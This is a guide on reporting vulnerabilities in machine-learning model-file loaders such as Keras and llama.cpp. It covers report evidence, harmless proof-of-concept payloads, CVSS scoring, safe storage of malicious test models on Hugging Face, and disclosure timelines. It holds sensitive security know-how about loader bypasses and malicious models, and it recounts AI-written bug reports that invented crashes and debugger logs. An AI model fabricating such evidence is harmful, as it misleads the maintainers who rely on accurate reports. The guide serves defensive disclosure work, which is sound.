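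| Code execution at load time | An inert payload that runs when a clean machine loads the file, and does not run with a control file | An attacker can act with the user's permissions | Whether the makers promised to prevent this, and how many people load files this way |

A crash proves little because loaders stop for many reasons. The file may have needed more memory than the machine has, or the loader may have detected that the file was damaged and correctly stopped. A crash can still matter to a company whose server loads strangers' files, since one bad file could take the service down. To claim anything more, the finder needs to know what the loader was doing when it stopped.

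Programmers usually find this out with a sanitizer, a checking tool built into a test copy of the program. It halts the program at an illegal memory access and records whether the access was a read or a write, and which source line made it. An illegal read may expose data, while an illegal write can change other data that the program relies on. The finder should then repeat the test on the ordinary release. When Liu and colleagues submitted 53 bug reports, maintainers rejected two, one of which described failures that appeared only with sanitizers turned on. Rejecting that report was arguably harsh, because a program can corrupt its own memory without crashing, but a visible effect in the released version would have answered the objection.

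A memory write is much more serious if the attacker can choose its value or location. A single file can't demonstrate that control, because any one value might be an accident. Even a controlled write doesn't show that the attacker can execute code. Modern operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses and refuse to run most data as code, so a test with those protections off doesn't show that the attacker can get past them, which is the hardest step.

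Maintainers don't need proof of code execution before they act. The developers of llama.cpp and PyTorch fixed memory-corruption flaws although neither public record describes a completed attack. A finder with a clear record of an illegal write can therefore report it immediately and state that they have not tried to run code with it. The maintainers can then start on a fix sooner, and nobody has to create a more dangerous file.

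When a model format lets files name functions to call, a report on a flaw in that format can demonstrate code execution without first showing a memory error. The Keras and Skops bypasses involved no memory errors, so the first successful test already showed code execution.

The finder must say when the code ran. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a bypass of Keras's safe mode in which a .keras file makes the loader load an attacker's SavedModel. The attacker's code runs during inference, when the user asks the model for a prediction, so a maintainer who only loaded the file might have seen nothing wrong.

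### The parts of a private report

huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive* advises people who report model-file problems to define the issue precisely, include evidence that others can reproduce, and analyse the impact. For a loader, this comes down to seven parts, each of which answers a doubt that a maintainer could reasonably have.

| Part | What to include | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions | The loader's release number or commit, plus the versions of Python and the operating system | The maintainers may have fixed the flaw already |
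| Loader call and flags | The function and every option the finder set | The finder may have turned a protection off |
| File hash | A fingerprint computed from the file's bytes | The maintainers may be testing a different or damaged file |
| Expected and observed results | What the documentation led the finder to expect, and the exact output | The loader may be working as its makers intended |
| Inert payload | A harmless action that leaves a visible trace | The file's instructions may never have run |
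| Benign control file | A nearly identical file without the malicious change | The loader or the test machine may do the same with any file |
| Root cause | The missing or mistaken check, and where it is in the source code | A fix may stop this one file and leave the flaw in place |

The inert payload should do one thing that the loader would never do by itself. Writing a small text file to a temporary folder is enough. The text should include a random string that the finder generated for this report, because a file with a common name could come from an earlier test. The payload should not use the network, read the user's data or need administrator rights. A harmful payload would give the maintainers a reason not to run the test, and it wouldn't strengthen the evidence, because a loader that lets a stranger's file write a chosen line of text has already run the stranger's instructions.

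The control file shows that the malicious change caused the result. Ideally, the finder builds both files with the same script and weights, so that they differ only in the part under suspicion. If the finder claims that a file gets past a protection, it helps to include a second control file that contains an openly forbidden request. The loader should reject this file, which would show that the protection was on during the test.

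Finders often get the root cause wrong, even when the flaw is real. Liu and colleagues found that, in reports maintainers confirmed as valid, the maintainers rejected 32.65% of the technical claims and 33.76% of the proposed fixes. It is safer to put the observed result first and the explanation in a separate paragraph, marked as a hypothesis if the finder has not tested it.

Liu and colleagues also measured which omissions were associated with rejection. Maintainers' odds of confirming a report were about a third lower when it did not name the affected component. The odds were 17% lower when reproduction steps were missing, and not measurably different when details of the environment were missing. These associations are across bugs of every kind, and they may not be causal, because careful reporters probably differ from careless ones in other ways too.

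Version numbers matter more for model files than the result about environments might suggest, because security promises change between releases. The public records of CVE-2026-1462 disagree about which releases are affected. OSV's entry under the CVE number lists only Keras 3.13.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* (2026), an entry for the same flaw from a database of Python packages, lists every release from 0.2.0 to 3.13.1. The longer list can't be right, because Keras had no safe mode to bypass before version 2.13. A finder can prevent this confusion by testing the newest release, the previous one and a much older one.

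### A worked example

Suppose someone finds a flaw in Weightbox, an invented library whose developers promise that it reads only weights from a file. A sufficient private report might contain the following.

| Part | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Promise | On 3 November 2026, the documentation for version 4.2.1 said that the loading function reads weights only and is safe for files from strangers |
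| Versions | Weightbox 4.2.1 and 4.1.0 are affected and 3.9.2 is not. Tests ran on Python 3.12 and Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Loader call and flags | The standard loading function with the file's path and no other options |
| File | One 48-kilobyte model file, with its full SHA-256 hash. The finder will send it by whatever private route the maintainers prefer |
| Expected result | The loader returns the weights or rejects the file |
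| Observed result | The loader returns the weights and a new text file appears in the temporary folder, in 10 out of 10 runs, each on a fresh virtual machine |
| Inert payload | Writes one line containing a random string. It does not use the network or read any files |
| Benign control | The same weights with an ordinary description. It loads, and no text file appears in 10 runs |
| Protection check | A file that openly asks for a forbidden function. The loader rejects it |
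| Root cause | The loader checks function names in the main description but apparently not in descriptions nested inside it. The finder has read the code but has not tested a fix |
| Not tested | Windows, and online services that use Weightbox |

A maintainer could check this in a few minutes. The last row keeps the reader from assuming that the finder has attacked a live service or knows how many are exposed.

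Suppose the finder had not made a control file, and the script that built the malicious file had accidentally run the payload once on the finder's laptop. The text file would already be in the temporary folder when the test began. The finder loads the malicious model, sees the text file and reports code execution. The maintainers try it on a clean machine, nothing happens, and they close the report. Loading a benign file first would have revealed the mistake, because the text file would have been there too.

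The report would also fail if its results depended on a non-default flag. Suppose the finder had copied the loading command from a tutorial, and the command included an option called "trust this file". The maintainers could reproduce every result in the table, but the report would show only that the option works as documented. The scoring rules lead to the same conclusion. The CVSS 3.1 *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the scoring system, tells analysts to assume the configuration an attack needs only if that configuration is reasonable, and its example of an unreasonable one is disabling security features.

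Maintainers of other software often receive reports that assume an earlier break-in and then present normal behaviour as a flaw. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a developer's complaint about recent submissions, describes one in which a web server exposed a sensitive system file, but only if its public folder already contained a link to that file. The technical steps in such a report may all be correct. The finder can avoid this mistake by starting from a fresh installation and recording every change the attack requires.

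### What huntr and llama.cpp require

The table compares huntr's guidelines with llama.cpp's *Security Policy* as it stood in March 2026.

| Question | huntr | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| What must the PoC show? | Clear impact, and that an attacker could exploit the flaw in real-world conditions | That it works. It must be a script, attached files or both |
| Must the finder describe the setup? | Yes, exactly, including extra arguments | The policy does not ask |
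| Does a crash qualify? | An exception in a local library with no networking is likely to count as "informational" | Not in the server, if it only causes denial of service. The policy does not exclude crashes in the core library or the GGUF parser |
| May AI write the report? | The guidelines contain no rule | AI may assist, but the maintainers refuse reports written exclusively by AI |
| What happens to a weak report? | huntr marks it informational if it shows no clear real-world impact and the maintainer takes no part | The maintainers may close it |

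huntr asks for more proof of impact. A finder with an illegal memory write in a GGUF file could satisfy llama.cpp's written rules by attaching the file, but might earn nothing from huntr without showing what an attacker would gain. That gives finders a reason to turn a memory bug into a working attack when the maintainers would have fixed it without one.

llama.cpp's requirement is easier to meet but leaves more out. The policy does not ask for versions, flags or a control file, so a report can comply and still cost a volunteer an afternoon. A finder who sends all seven parts to either organisation will meet its requirements for evidence, as long as the report stays short. huntr tells finders that longer reports are not necessarily better.

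Under either set of rules, a report fails if it demonstrates something the makers never promised to prevent, however good the demonstration is. huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive* recounts how a researcher hid a payload in a llamafile, a file that packages a language model with the program that runs it. The demonstration worked, but llamafile's lead developer did not consider the finding a vulnerability. An unmodified llamafile is already a program, so a benign control would also have run code.

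### How AI-written reports changed what maintainers demand

llama.cpp's rules used to be looser. The earlier version of its policy let people use AI to find flaws and write reports if they disclosed how they had used it and reviewed the result thoroughly by hand. It did not require a PoC. By March 2026, the policy required a working one and ruled out reports written entirely by AI. The policy gives no reason for the change, but maintainers elsewhere were complaining loudly about AI-written reports at the time.

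The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, closed the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides from October, examines one of the bad reports. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session that supposedly recorded it was invented. After enough reports like this, maintainers have little reason to accept a pasted error log as evidence and need a file they can run.

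curl reopened its reporting channel on the bounty platform HackerOne in March 2026. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, though, and almost all showed signs of AI use. The project was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher rate than before the AI boom. Many more described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. In the October slides, Stenberg calls AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". The better reports also take longer to assess, from hours to days each.

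This new kind of error, a real crash reported with an unsupported claim, is at the bottom of the evidence scale. Good writing no longer suggests that someone has done careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, likewise finds that the hard part is now telling whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability.

In March 2026, the team that runs Google's bounty for open-source software said it would require "higher-quality proof", according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This apparently did not reduce the team's workload enough. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme from 1 October. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions,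 "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027. The programme covers Protocol Buffers, the format used by ONNX and SavedModel files.

Figures from Liu and colleagues help explain why maintainers ask for proof they can run. The share of bug reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers could count only what people disclosed or others suspected. Reports with AI involvement were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but maintainers were no more likely to confirm them. Reports had 2.25 times the odds of being confirmed when people used AI to reproduce the failure, while using it to write the report made no significant difference.

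Maintainers also rejected eight of the 34 reproducers (files or steps meant to trigger the bug) that were openly AI-generated, or 23.53%, compared with 5.14% of the rest. The gap is too large to put down to chance, but with only 34 AI-generated reproducers, its true size could be much smaller or larger. The difference supports the rule that anyone who submits an AI-generated reproducer should run it first.

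Some maintainers doubt that outside reports are worth the trouble. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who led the security team for the Go programming language for years, writes that maintainers used to owe reporters a prompt answer because reporters brought them rare insight. Now maintainers can run the same AI tools themselves, and the bottleneck is working out which findings are real. Valsorda argues that outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them.

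This is a strong argument against sending raw AI output, but a weaker one against sending a finding that maintainers can confirm in minutes. Outsiders can do the checking. In a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Liu and colleagues also checked their own 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. They reduced each PoC to the smallest input that worked, reran it on the latest version, and had colleagues look for mistakes in the test setup. When the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 37 of the 53, or about 70%, compared with 25.51% in the main dataset. The comparison favors the method because security researchers wrote all 53 reports and chose which bugs to include, but maintainers rejected only two, which is still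 a good result.

Sources agree less on whether a report should include a patch. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group for open-source security, says that patches and PoC code matter more than ever. Stenberg complains that reports rarely contain fixes, but adds that the fix is usually quick once the project has confirmed a flaw. If assessing a report takes hours or days and fixing the flaw does not, good evidence saves the maintainer more time than a patch would. Maintainers also reject about a third of the fixes that come with valid reports. A finder with one spare hour would therefore help more by working on the control file than by writing a patch.

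### Why one Keras flaw has two scores

Reports usually propose a severity score, and for model files the disagreement is often about one setting in the CVSS formula. OSV's two entries for CVE-2026-1462 describe the flaw in identical words, but the entry that treats the attack as local scores it 7.8, and the one that treats it as coming over a network scores it 8.8.

CVSS 3 adds an impact figure to an exploitability figure and rounds the total up to one decimal place. The impact figure depends on how much secrecy, integrity and availability the victim loses. Code execution usually counts as a high loss of all three. Each high loss has the value 0.56, which leaves 0.44:

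Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

Exploitability multiplies a constant by four values. The attack vector (AV) represents how remote the attacker can be. The others are 0.77 for an attack that works reliably, 0.85 because the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine, and 0.62 because the victim has to do something, in this case use the file:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62

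The result is 2.84 for a network attack (AV = 0.85) and 1.83 for a local one (AV = 0.55). Checking the sums requires the extra decimals, because the rounded values 5.87 and 1.83 add up to 7.70, while the unrounded total is 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8. The table adds two other cases.

| Case | Impact | Exploitability | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution, network, user must act | 5.873 | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
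| Code execution, local, user must act | 5.873 | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| Loss of availability only, local, user must act | 3.595 | 1.835 | 5.430 | 5.5 |
| Code execution, network, no user action | 5.873 | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |

FIRST's *User Guide* supports the local label fairly directly. It says that a flaw in reading documents should typically score as local, even if the victim got the document from a website. Its example is a browser that downloads a malicious office document and passes it to a separate, vulnerable office program. Downloading a .keras file and opening it with Keras is much the same. Under CVSS 2, however, analysts treated malicious downloads as network attacks, as the security company Tripwire noted in a critique of version 3.

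The same guide also supports the network label. Keras is a library, and the guide's advice is to score a library for the "reasonable worst-case implementation scenario". For example, analysts would score an image-conversion library as network because programs that use it may accept images from strangers online. Programs that use Keras may accept models from strangers too. The difference between versions doesn't explain the disagreement, because FIRST added this advice in version 3.1, yet the Keras entry that uses version 3.1 has the local score and the entry that uses version 3.0 has the network score.

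Neither "network" nor "local" fits a model file well, because the definitions depend on which program receives the data, while the labels are meant to reflect how many people could attack. FIRST's specification scores network attacks higher on the assumption that more people could carry them out. Anyone with an account on a model hub can publish a file for anyone to download, so by that reasoning the attack is as remote as any. But Keras may only be reading a file from the user's own disk, which makes the attack local by definition.

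Loaders also differ in how they get their files. Some libraries download a model from a hub and load it in a single command. The vulnerable program then receives the malicious data itself, as a flawed browser does, which would count as a network attack under FIRST's guidance. An online service that loads every uploaded model without anyone's approval is more exposed, and the same flaw scores 9.8 there if the service requires no login. The 8.8 therefore best fits a tool that downloads a model when its user asks for one, and the 7.8 best fits a person opening a saved file. For CVE-2026-1462, the lower score fits a person using Keras directly, but the higher one is defensible under the advice on libraries. FIRST recommends stating the assumption beside the score and calculating a new score for each product that uses the library.

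The dispute matters less than the one-point difference suggests. Both scores are in CVSS's "high" band and far above 4.0, the score at which, according to FIRST, a flaw puts a merchant in breach of the payment-card industry's security rules. What the finder proves affects the score more. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026), a listing for an unpublished llama.cpp flaw, gives a score of 5.5 for a local attack that affects only availability. Proving code execution instead would add 2.3 points and raise the flaw from medium to high.

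FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. A finder who has shown only a crash should therefore propose the score for a crash, even if code execution seems likely. They should also list every setting behind the score, so that a maintainer who disagrees can change one value and see the effect.

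## Storing and sharing the demonstration file

To prove that a model file can run code, a finder has to build a working malicious model. A harmless payload protects people who load the file, but anyone who obtains it can replace the payload with a harmful one. People may also load the file by mistake because it looks like any other model, whereas a proof of concept for a web server is usually a script that somebody has to run on purpose.

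Some people load suspicious models despite warning signs. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (February 2024) describes several such models. One had a warning on its description page not to download it. Users complained that another model from the same account contained a dangerous payload, and JFrog took these users to be victims. Hugging Face blocked that model after several reports.

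A written warning does not help when a program loads the file automatically. The security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that a malicious model could take over a service that converted other people's models to a safer format. Models also reach people who never visit Hugging Face. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how Google and Microsoft offer Hugging Face models to their own cloud customers. A finder should therefore give the file to as few people as the report requires.

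### Keeping the file local or sending it privately

The demonstration file is safest on the finder's own computer, in a folder that no backup or sharing service copies. A password-protected archive stops other programs from opening it as a model.

Instead of sending the file, the finder may be able to send a short script that builds it. The maintainers can then make their own copy, and no loader will open the script as a model. llama.cpp's maintainers accept either the file or a script. The script may produce slightly different bytes on another machine, so the maintainers should compare their copy with the hash in the report.

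If the maintainers need the file itself, the next choice is to attach it to a private advisory, which only the finder and the people handling the report can read. Digregorio and colleagues used GitHub's private advisories for all three Skops flaws. Before attaching the file, the finder should check whether it will become public when the maintainers publish the advisory.

### Gated repositories and huntr's reviewer

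Finders who report to huntr's model-file programme often use a gated repository on Hugging Face. They upload the proof of concept, close the repository to the public and give access to one account, protectai-bot, which belongs to the reviewers. huntr stopped taking reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 but kept this programme open. Its page, *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*, advertises up to $3,000 for a flaw, or $1,500 if it involves pickle.

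Protect AI, the company behind that account, makes one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses. In *4M Models Scanned* (2025), it said it had received over 200 reports through the programme and used them to improve the scanner. This helps explain why the reviewers want a real file as well as a description.

After turning on the gate, the finder has to switch it to manual approval to control who can download the file. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the hub approves every request automatically by default, so anyone with an account can download the file after agreeing to share a username and email address. With manual approval on, the finder can add the reviewer's account by name. A finder who uploads through an employer's organisation account should also turn on a separate setting that makes colleagues request access, although the organisation's administrators can still open the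 file.

Gating restricts access to the files, but the description page stays public. One finder handled this well on a page headed *Gated security PoC artifact*. The finder gave the file's format and status ("reported, under review") and wrote that only the assigned reviewer could have access, that the file was not a usable model, and that the details were in the private report. Hugging Face's standard page layout still included an option for visitors to ask for a company to host the model.

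Other finders have put the information that the gate was supposed to protect in the public description. One printed the payload there. Hugging Face had also added ready-made commands for running the model to that page, although the finder had declared the file malicious. A repository's name can also reveal too much if it identifies the faulty component, because an attacker then has far less code to search. The name and description need to include only a warning that the file is dangerous, its format and a contact.

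The arrangement also depends on the reviewer's account working. One finder reported being unable to give the account access for a time, although this was possible again by May 2026. A finder with this problem should ask huntr for another private route rather than switch to automatic approval, which would let in everyone else as well.

huntr's *Participation Terms* forbid contributors to post a submission on any other platform without written approval, or to disclose it to any third party. The terms do not mention gated repositories, and it is unclear how strictly they apply to model-file reports. Read literally, they could stop a finder from sending the same file to the loader's maintainers. A finder who intends to do that should get huntr's approval in writing before submitting.

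### Asking the hub for permission

To test Hugging Face's scanners, Digregorio and colleagues had to upload working exploits, each of which opened a command shell on the computer that loaded it. They told Hugging Face their purpose before uploading any malicious models. The company replied that "we grant you permission to upload your models" if this was for security and research, and asked them to share anything interesting they found. The researchers later sent the complete paper privately to Hugging Face and the other affected organisations before releasing it more widely.

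This permission mattered because Hugging Face's written rules contain no obvious exception for research. They prohibit "content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", a clause reproduced in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies. The clause does not distinguish a researcher's test from an attack, and Hugging Face can remove the content and suspend or terminate the account. The policy dates from 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no change by 21 October 2026.

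It is better to write to the hub before uploading the demonstration file, explain what the file does and who will have access, and keep the reply. Code that only writes a marker file may not be malicious, but the hub could close the finder's account before the finder has a chance to argue this.

GitHub is more permissive with ordinary exploit code. It allows research into vulnerabilities and malware, assumes that people who post it mean well, and prohibits using the site to directly support unlawful attacks. If attackers abuse a research file very widely, GitHub will usually put it behind a login and remove it only as a last resort. But GitHub does not regard npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for research, because people use it mainly to install and run code.

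A model hub is more like npm than like GitHub's code hosting. Someone can read exploit code on GitHub without running it, while many programs download a model from Hugging Face and load it in one step. This justifies a stricter rule for model files. But Hugging Face already grants exceptions by letter, and publishing the conditions for them would help finders.

The remaining choice, a public upload with a warning, is hard to justify while the flaw is unfixed. Digregorio and colleagues asked first even though the flaws they demonstrated were already public. A public upload is easier to justify for a harmless test file. In *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face illustrates an infected file with a public repository named after EICAR, a harmless file that people use to test antivirus software.

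### When a test looks like an attack

On 20 January 2025, ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious software, reported two models to Hugging Face, which removed them in less than 24 hours. Both contained a reverse shell, code that makes the victim's computer connect to another machine and accept commands from it. That machine's address was written into the file. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe, and Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimated from screenshots that the models had been online for more than eight months.

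ReversingLabs thought the files looked "more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method". The uploader had not imitated a popular model or chosen a name that people might type by mistake. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, so they would have been a poor way to attack ordinary users.

CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* and heise online repeated the same judgement, but both were reporting on ReversingLabs' work, so it is one company's impression. Help Net Security added that one model's name resembled those in JFrog's 2024 investigation, where there had also been signs of researchers at work. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry group, lists the case in a catalogue of supply-chain compromises. The entry, *nullifAI*, describes the files simply as malicious.

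JFrog had tried harder to establish intent in the earlier case. One of the addresses belonged to a South Korean research network, which suggested an academic test. JFrog then set up an isolated computer containing fake secrets and connected it to the suspected attacker's server. The connection ended after a day without any commands being sent, which could mean that the experiment had been abandoned or that an attacker had recognised the trap.

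According to JFrog, researchers' payloads usually do something harmless, such as opening a web page, and researchers should not publish real working exploits. ReversingLabs followed this principle in its own experiments, using test files that only wrote text to disk. A model containing a reverse shell breaks the principle, but its author was not necessarily a criminal.

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, used a reverse shell in a legitimate study. They registered the name of a deleted Hugging Face account, uploaded a model under its old name and deployed it through Google's cloud service. The model connected back to their servers, proving they had gained access to the machine running it. They then removed the payload from the repository, but any other customer who deployed the model before then could presumably have given them access too. An inert payload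 would have been safer for bystanders but would have shown less about what an attacker could reach.

Tests like these also distort counts of real attacks. JFrog wrote that it had found about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". But according to an Ars Technica article reprinted by the security news site HITB (2024), most of the roughly 100 models JFrog had flagged appeared to be benign proofs of concept, and JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious".

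Hugging Face was right to remove the two models without first working out who had made them. Anyone who loaded one faced the same risk whatever its author intended, and an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher. A finder who wants to be believed needs evidence that predates the upload, such as the hub's written permission or a private report containing the file's hash.

### Labelling and removing the file

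The first line of the description should say that the file is a malicious test file and that nobody should load it. GitHub recommends such a disclaimer for harmful research content, along with a contact address so that worried users can reach the owner directly. The filename should also include a warning, because people may copy the file without its description.

Finders cannot rely on the hub's scanners to warn people who download the file. Hugging Face scans every file at each commit (each saved change to a repository), but a missing result may mean the scan is still queued or has failed. One of the Keras exploits from the Milan study stayed in a scanner's queue even after the researchers uploaded it again, so it never received a final label. JFrog noted in 2024 that Hugging Face let people download pickle models it had marked unsafe.

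Once the reviewer confirms that they have the file and no longer need the online copy, the finder should delete the whole repository. Hugging Face advises owners to remove a flagged file, after which the repository appears as safe again. But the file may remain in the repository's history, because Hugging Face repositories use Git, which keeps earlier versions.

The finder should keep the account that hosts the file. Saraf and Balassiano found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and recreate its repositories. An attacker could then put a harmful model at the address given in an old vulnerability report, where a maintainer might expect the original inert file. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but this protects only customers of its own service.

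### If the file leaks

A leak may be as simple as a gate left on automatic approval over a weekend. The finder should act in this order:

1. Save the access report while the repository still exists. Hugging Face lets owners download a list of everyone who requested access, with their usernames, email addresses, request times and current status. It shows who could have downloaded the file, though not who did.
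2. Revoke everyone's access and delete the repository. If the reviewer still needs the file, send it by a private route.
3. Tell the maintainers and the reviewer the same day. They need the file's hash, the period when it was exposed and an honest description of what the payload does. They may decide to publish a warning earlier than planned.
4. Ask the hub to look for copies and the scanner companies to detect them. A hash identifies only exact copies, so the scanner companies also need a private explanation of the flaw.

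Deleting the original file doesn't delete copies that other people have made. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on AI models of real people in 2025, its users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Few people would make that effort for an obscure test file, but an attacker needs only one copy. If a stranger had access to the file, the maintainers should plan the fix as if an attacker has it.

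## Choosing whom to tell and how long to wait

Once the demonstration file is tested and safely stored, the finder must decide who should read the report first. For a flaw in a single maintained library, that is nearly always the project's security contact. The choice is harder when nobody answers, or when several programs read the same format.

### What each channel offers

| Channel | What the finder gains | What can go wrong |
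|---|---|---|
| The project's private advisory form | Direct contact with the people who will write the fix | Nobody answers, or a volunteer closes the report |
| A parent company's security team | Paid staff and a tracked case | The team may judge the software differently from its developers |
| A bounty platform | Payment, and a reviewer other than the maintainers | The platform may reject the report as out of scope, or forbid the finder to tell anyone else |
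| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Contacts at many vendors, and help in enforcing a deadline | The finder has less control over the date |
| A CNA outside the project | A CVE that does not need the maintainers' approval | The flaw gets a public identifier while nobody is fixing it |

The project's own form is the first place to send a report unless the developers ask for something else. The security page for RAPIDS, NVIDIA's set of data-science libraries, lists NVIDIA's web form first, as "the fastest path to triage and tracking", and GitHub's private form third.

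Reporting to the parent company worked less well with Keras, where Google's security team turned down the HDF5 report that the Keras developers later accepted through GitHub. The researchers had also emailed the address in Keras's security policy and received no reply. But HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) records an acknowledgement within two days after its researchers reported a different flaw through the process in Keras's security file. One unanswered email is therefore weak evidence that a project ignores reports, and the finder should try another address before giving up.

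Reporting channels can also close. Google's open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product flaws in October 2026. Even an open channel does not guarantee a fix before publication. In January 2026, Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) relayed a notice of memory corruption in llama.cpp's server. The notice linked to an advisory on the project's own GitHub page but said that no fix existed at the time of publication.

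Several organisations can assign a CVE for the same project. GitHub assigned the one in OSV's *CVE-2025-52566*, which covers a llama.cpp text-processing flaw that the maintainers had patched. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, assigned the one in OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), which covers a flaw in reading GGUF files. That record appeared in September 2026, although the newest build it lists dates from before July 2025. A third organisation, VulDB, assigned a CVE after GitHub had automatically closed a public report for inactivity, according to the security company Intruder's database entry *CVE-2026-78147* (2026). A CVE helps users find out about a flaw but does not oblige anyone to fix it.

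### huntr's deadlines and its withdrawal from open-source reports

For a few years, huntr gave finders a rough publication date even when maintainers did not respond. Under its guidelines as of September 2025, only the reporter, the maintainers huntr had contacted and the site's administrators could read a new report. If the maintainers did not respond, huntr would decide within 45 days whether the report was valid. It scheduled the report and any CVE for publication 90 days after submission, though maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension.

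huntr calls its model-file programme a beta. It aims to review submissions within 45 days but says it cannot confirm CVE assignments or public disclosure dates. The bounties are attractive, but a finder who accepts these conditions does not know when, or whether, users will hear about the flaw. huntr's ban on telling third parties makes this worse if it also covers the loader's maintainers.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, acquired huntr in July 2025. In its notice about the changes that followed, huntr set out this timetable for the open-source programme:

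| Date in 2026 | What huntr announced |
|---|---|
| 30 June | No new reports about open-source software |
| 31 July | All open-source reports locked, with no further processing or bounties |
| 30 August | End of assured access to old reports |
| End of October | No guarantee that the data still exists |

huntr said it wanted to relieve maintainers of the work of checking reports. It now runs competitions in which people attack AI systems that it controls, and it advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub's private advisories. The model-file programme remains open to ordinary submissions. huntr plans to turn it into a competition eventually, but has promised ample notice and says it will process every pending report first.

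The closure left unresolved any reports still in the queue on 31 July. huntr said it would keep them "strictly private", so the old 90-day publication date no longer applies to them, and the maintainers may never have read them. A finder in this position should ask huntr in writing whether its terms still apply, then send the report again through the project's own channel. Finders also needed to save their correspondence before the end of October, because the date of the first report is their main evidence that they gave the maintainers enough time.

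### Why a GGUF flaw may need several reports

A .keras file is usually opened in Keras, but many programs read GGUF files. Tokarev and Itach, who work for the security company Cyera, describe llama.cpp as the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. *Security Advisory* (2026) adds text-generation-webui to the list. A program that bundles llama.cpp's parser also includes the parser's bugs, and its users stay exposed until its developers ship the repaired version.

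Copies of the same code can also receive a fix at different times. The GGUF parser belongs to ggml, a library that exists both inside llama.cpp and as a separate project. When the llama.cpp maintainers fixed the integer overflow of July 2025, they at first repaired only the copy inside llama.cpp. In Debian's *Bug#1109124* (2025), a developer who packages the software for the Linux distribution Debian noted that the main ggml project did not yet have the fix. The packager could not update llama.cpp alone, because the newest version would not build with the older ggml. The packager planned to ask the developers to copy the fix to the main project, and to do so automatically whenever someone reported a CVE. Debian's security tracker lists a separate fixed version for each package. Judging by the date in ggml's version number, the delay was short.

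Other programs have their own loading code. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* describes a flaw in Ollama's GGUF handling, CVE-2026-7482, that let a remote attacker read memory without logging in. Ollama's developers fixed it in version 0.17.1. A fix to llama.cpp would not have helped. The llama.cpp repository contains two readers, one in C++ and one in Python. According to *Security Advisory* (2026), a post to the oss-security mailing list, the Python reader lacked a size limit that the C++ reader enforced.

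The finder should therefore run the demonstration file through llama.cpp, the separate ggml library and a few popular programs with their own loaders. The first report goes to the project where the faulty code originated, with a list of the other programs that failed. llm-d, an open-source project, similarly advises people who find a flaw in software it depends on to use that software's own reporting process, if it has one. A program with an independent parser needs its own report, because its developers will have to write their own fix.

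If more than two or three projects need to change their code, using a coordinator is worth the loss of control. The first project to publish a fix reveals the flaw to anyone who watches its code, so the others need to have their fixes ready at about the same time. The finder should also check the fix. Intruder records a later GGUF flaw that bypassed the July 2025 fix because the maintainers had overlooked parts of the same file, so everyone who had received the first report needed a second one.

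### Two waits, with and without a fix

On 30 July 2025, HiddenLayer reported a flaw in Keras that let a model file run code during loading even with safe mode on. The developers published a fix two weeks later, on 13 August, and HiddenLayer wrote to them that day about publishing together. On 25 August the developers agreed that the flaw could have a CVE. By 25 September they had not replied about a joint publication, and HiddenLayer published alone on 17 October, 79 days after its report.

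HiddenLayer published 79 days after reporting the flaw, well within the usual 90, but 65 of those days came after the fix. Keras is open source, so during that time anyone could compare the old and new code to look for the flaw. Users had less reason to update quickly because no advisory explained why the update mattered. HiddenLayer could reasonably have published in mid-September, which would still have given users the 30 days that Project Zero then allowed after a patch.

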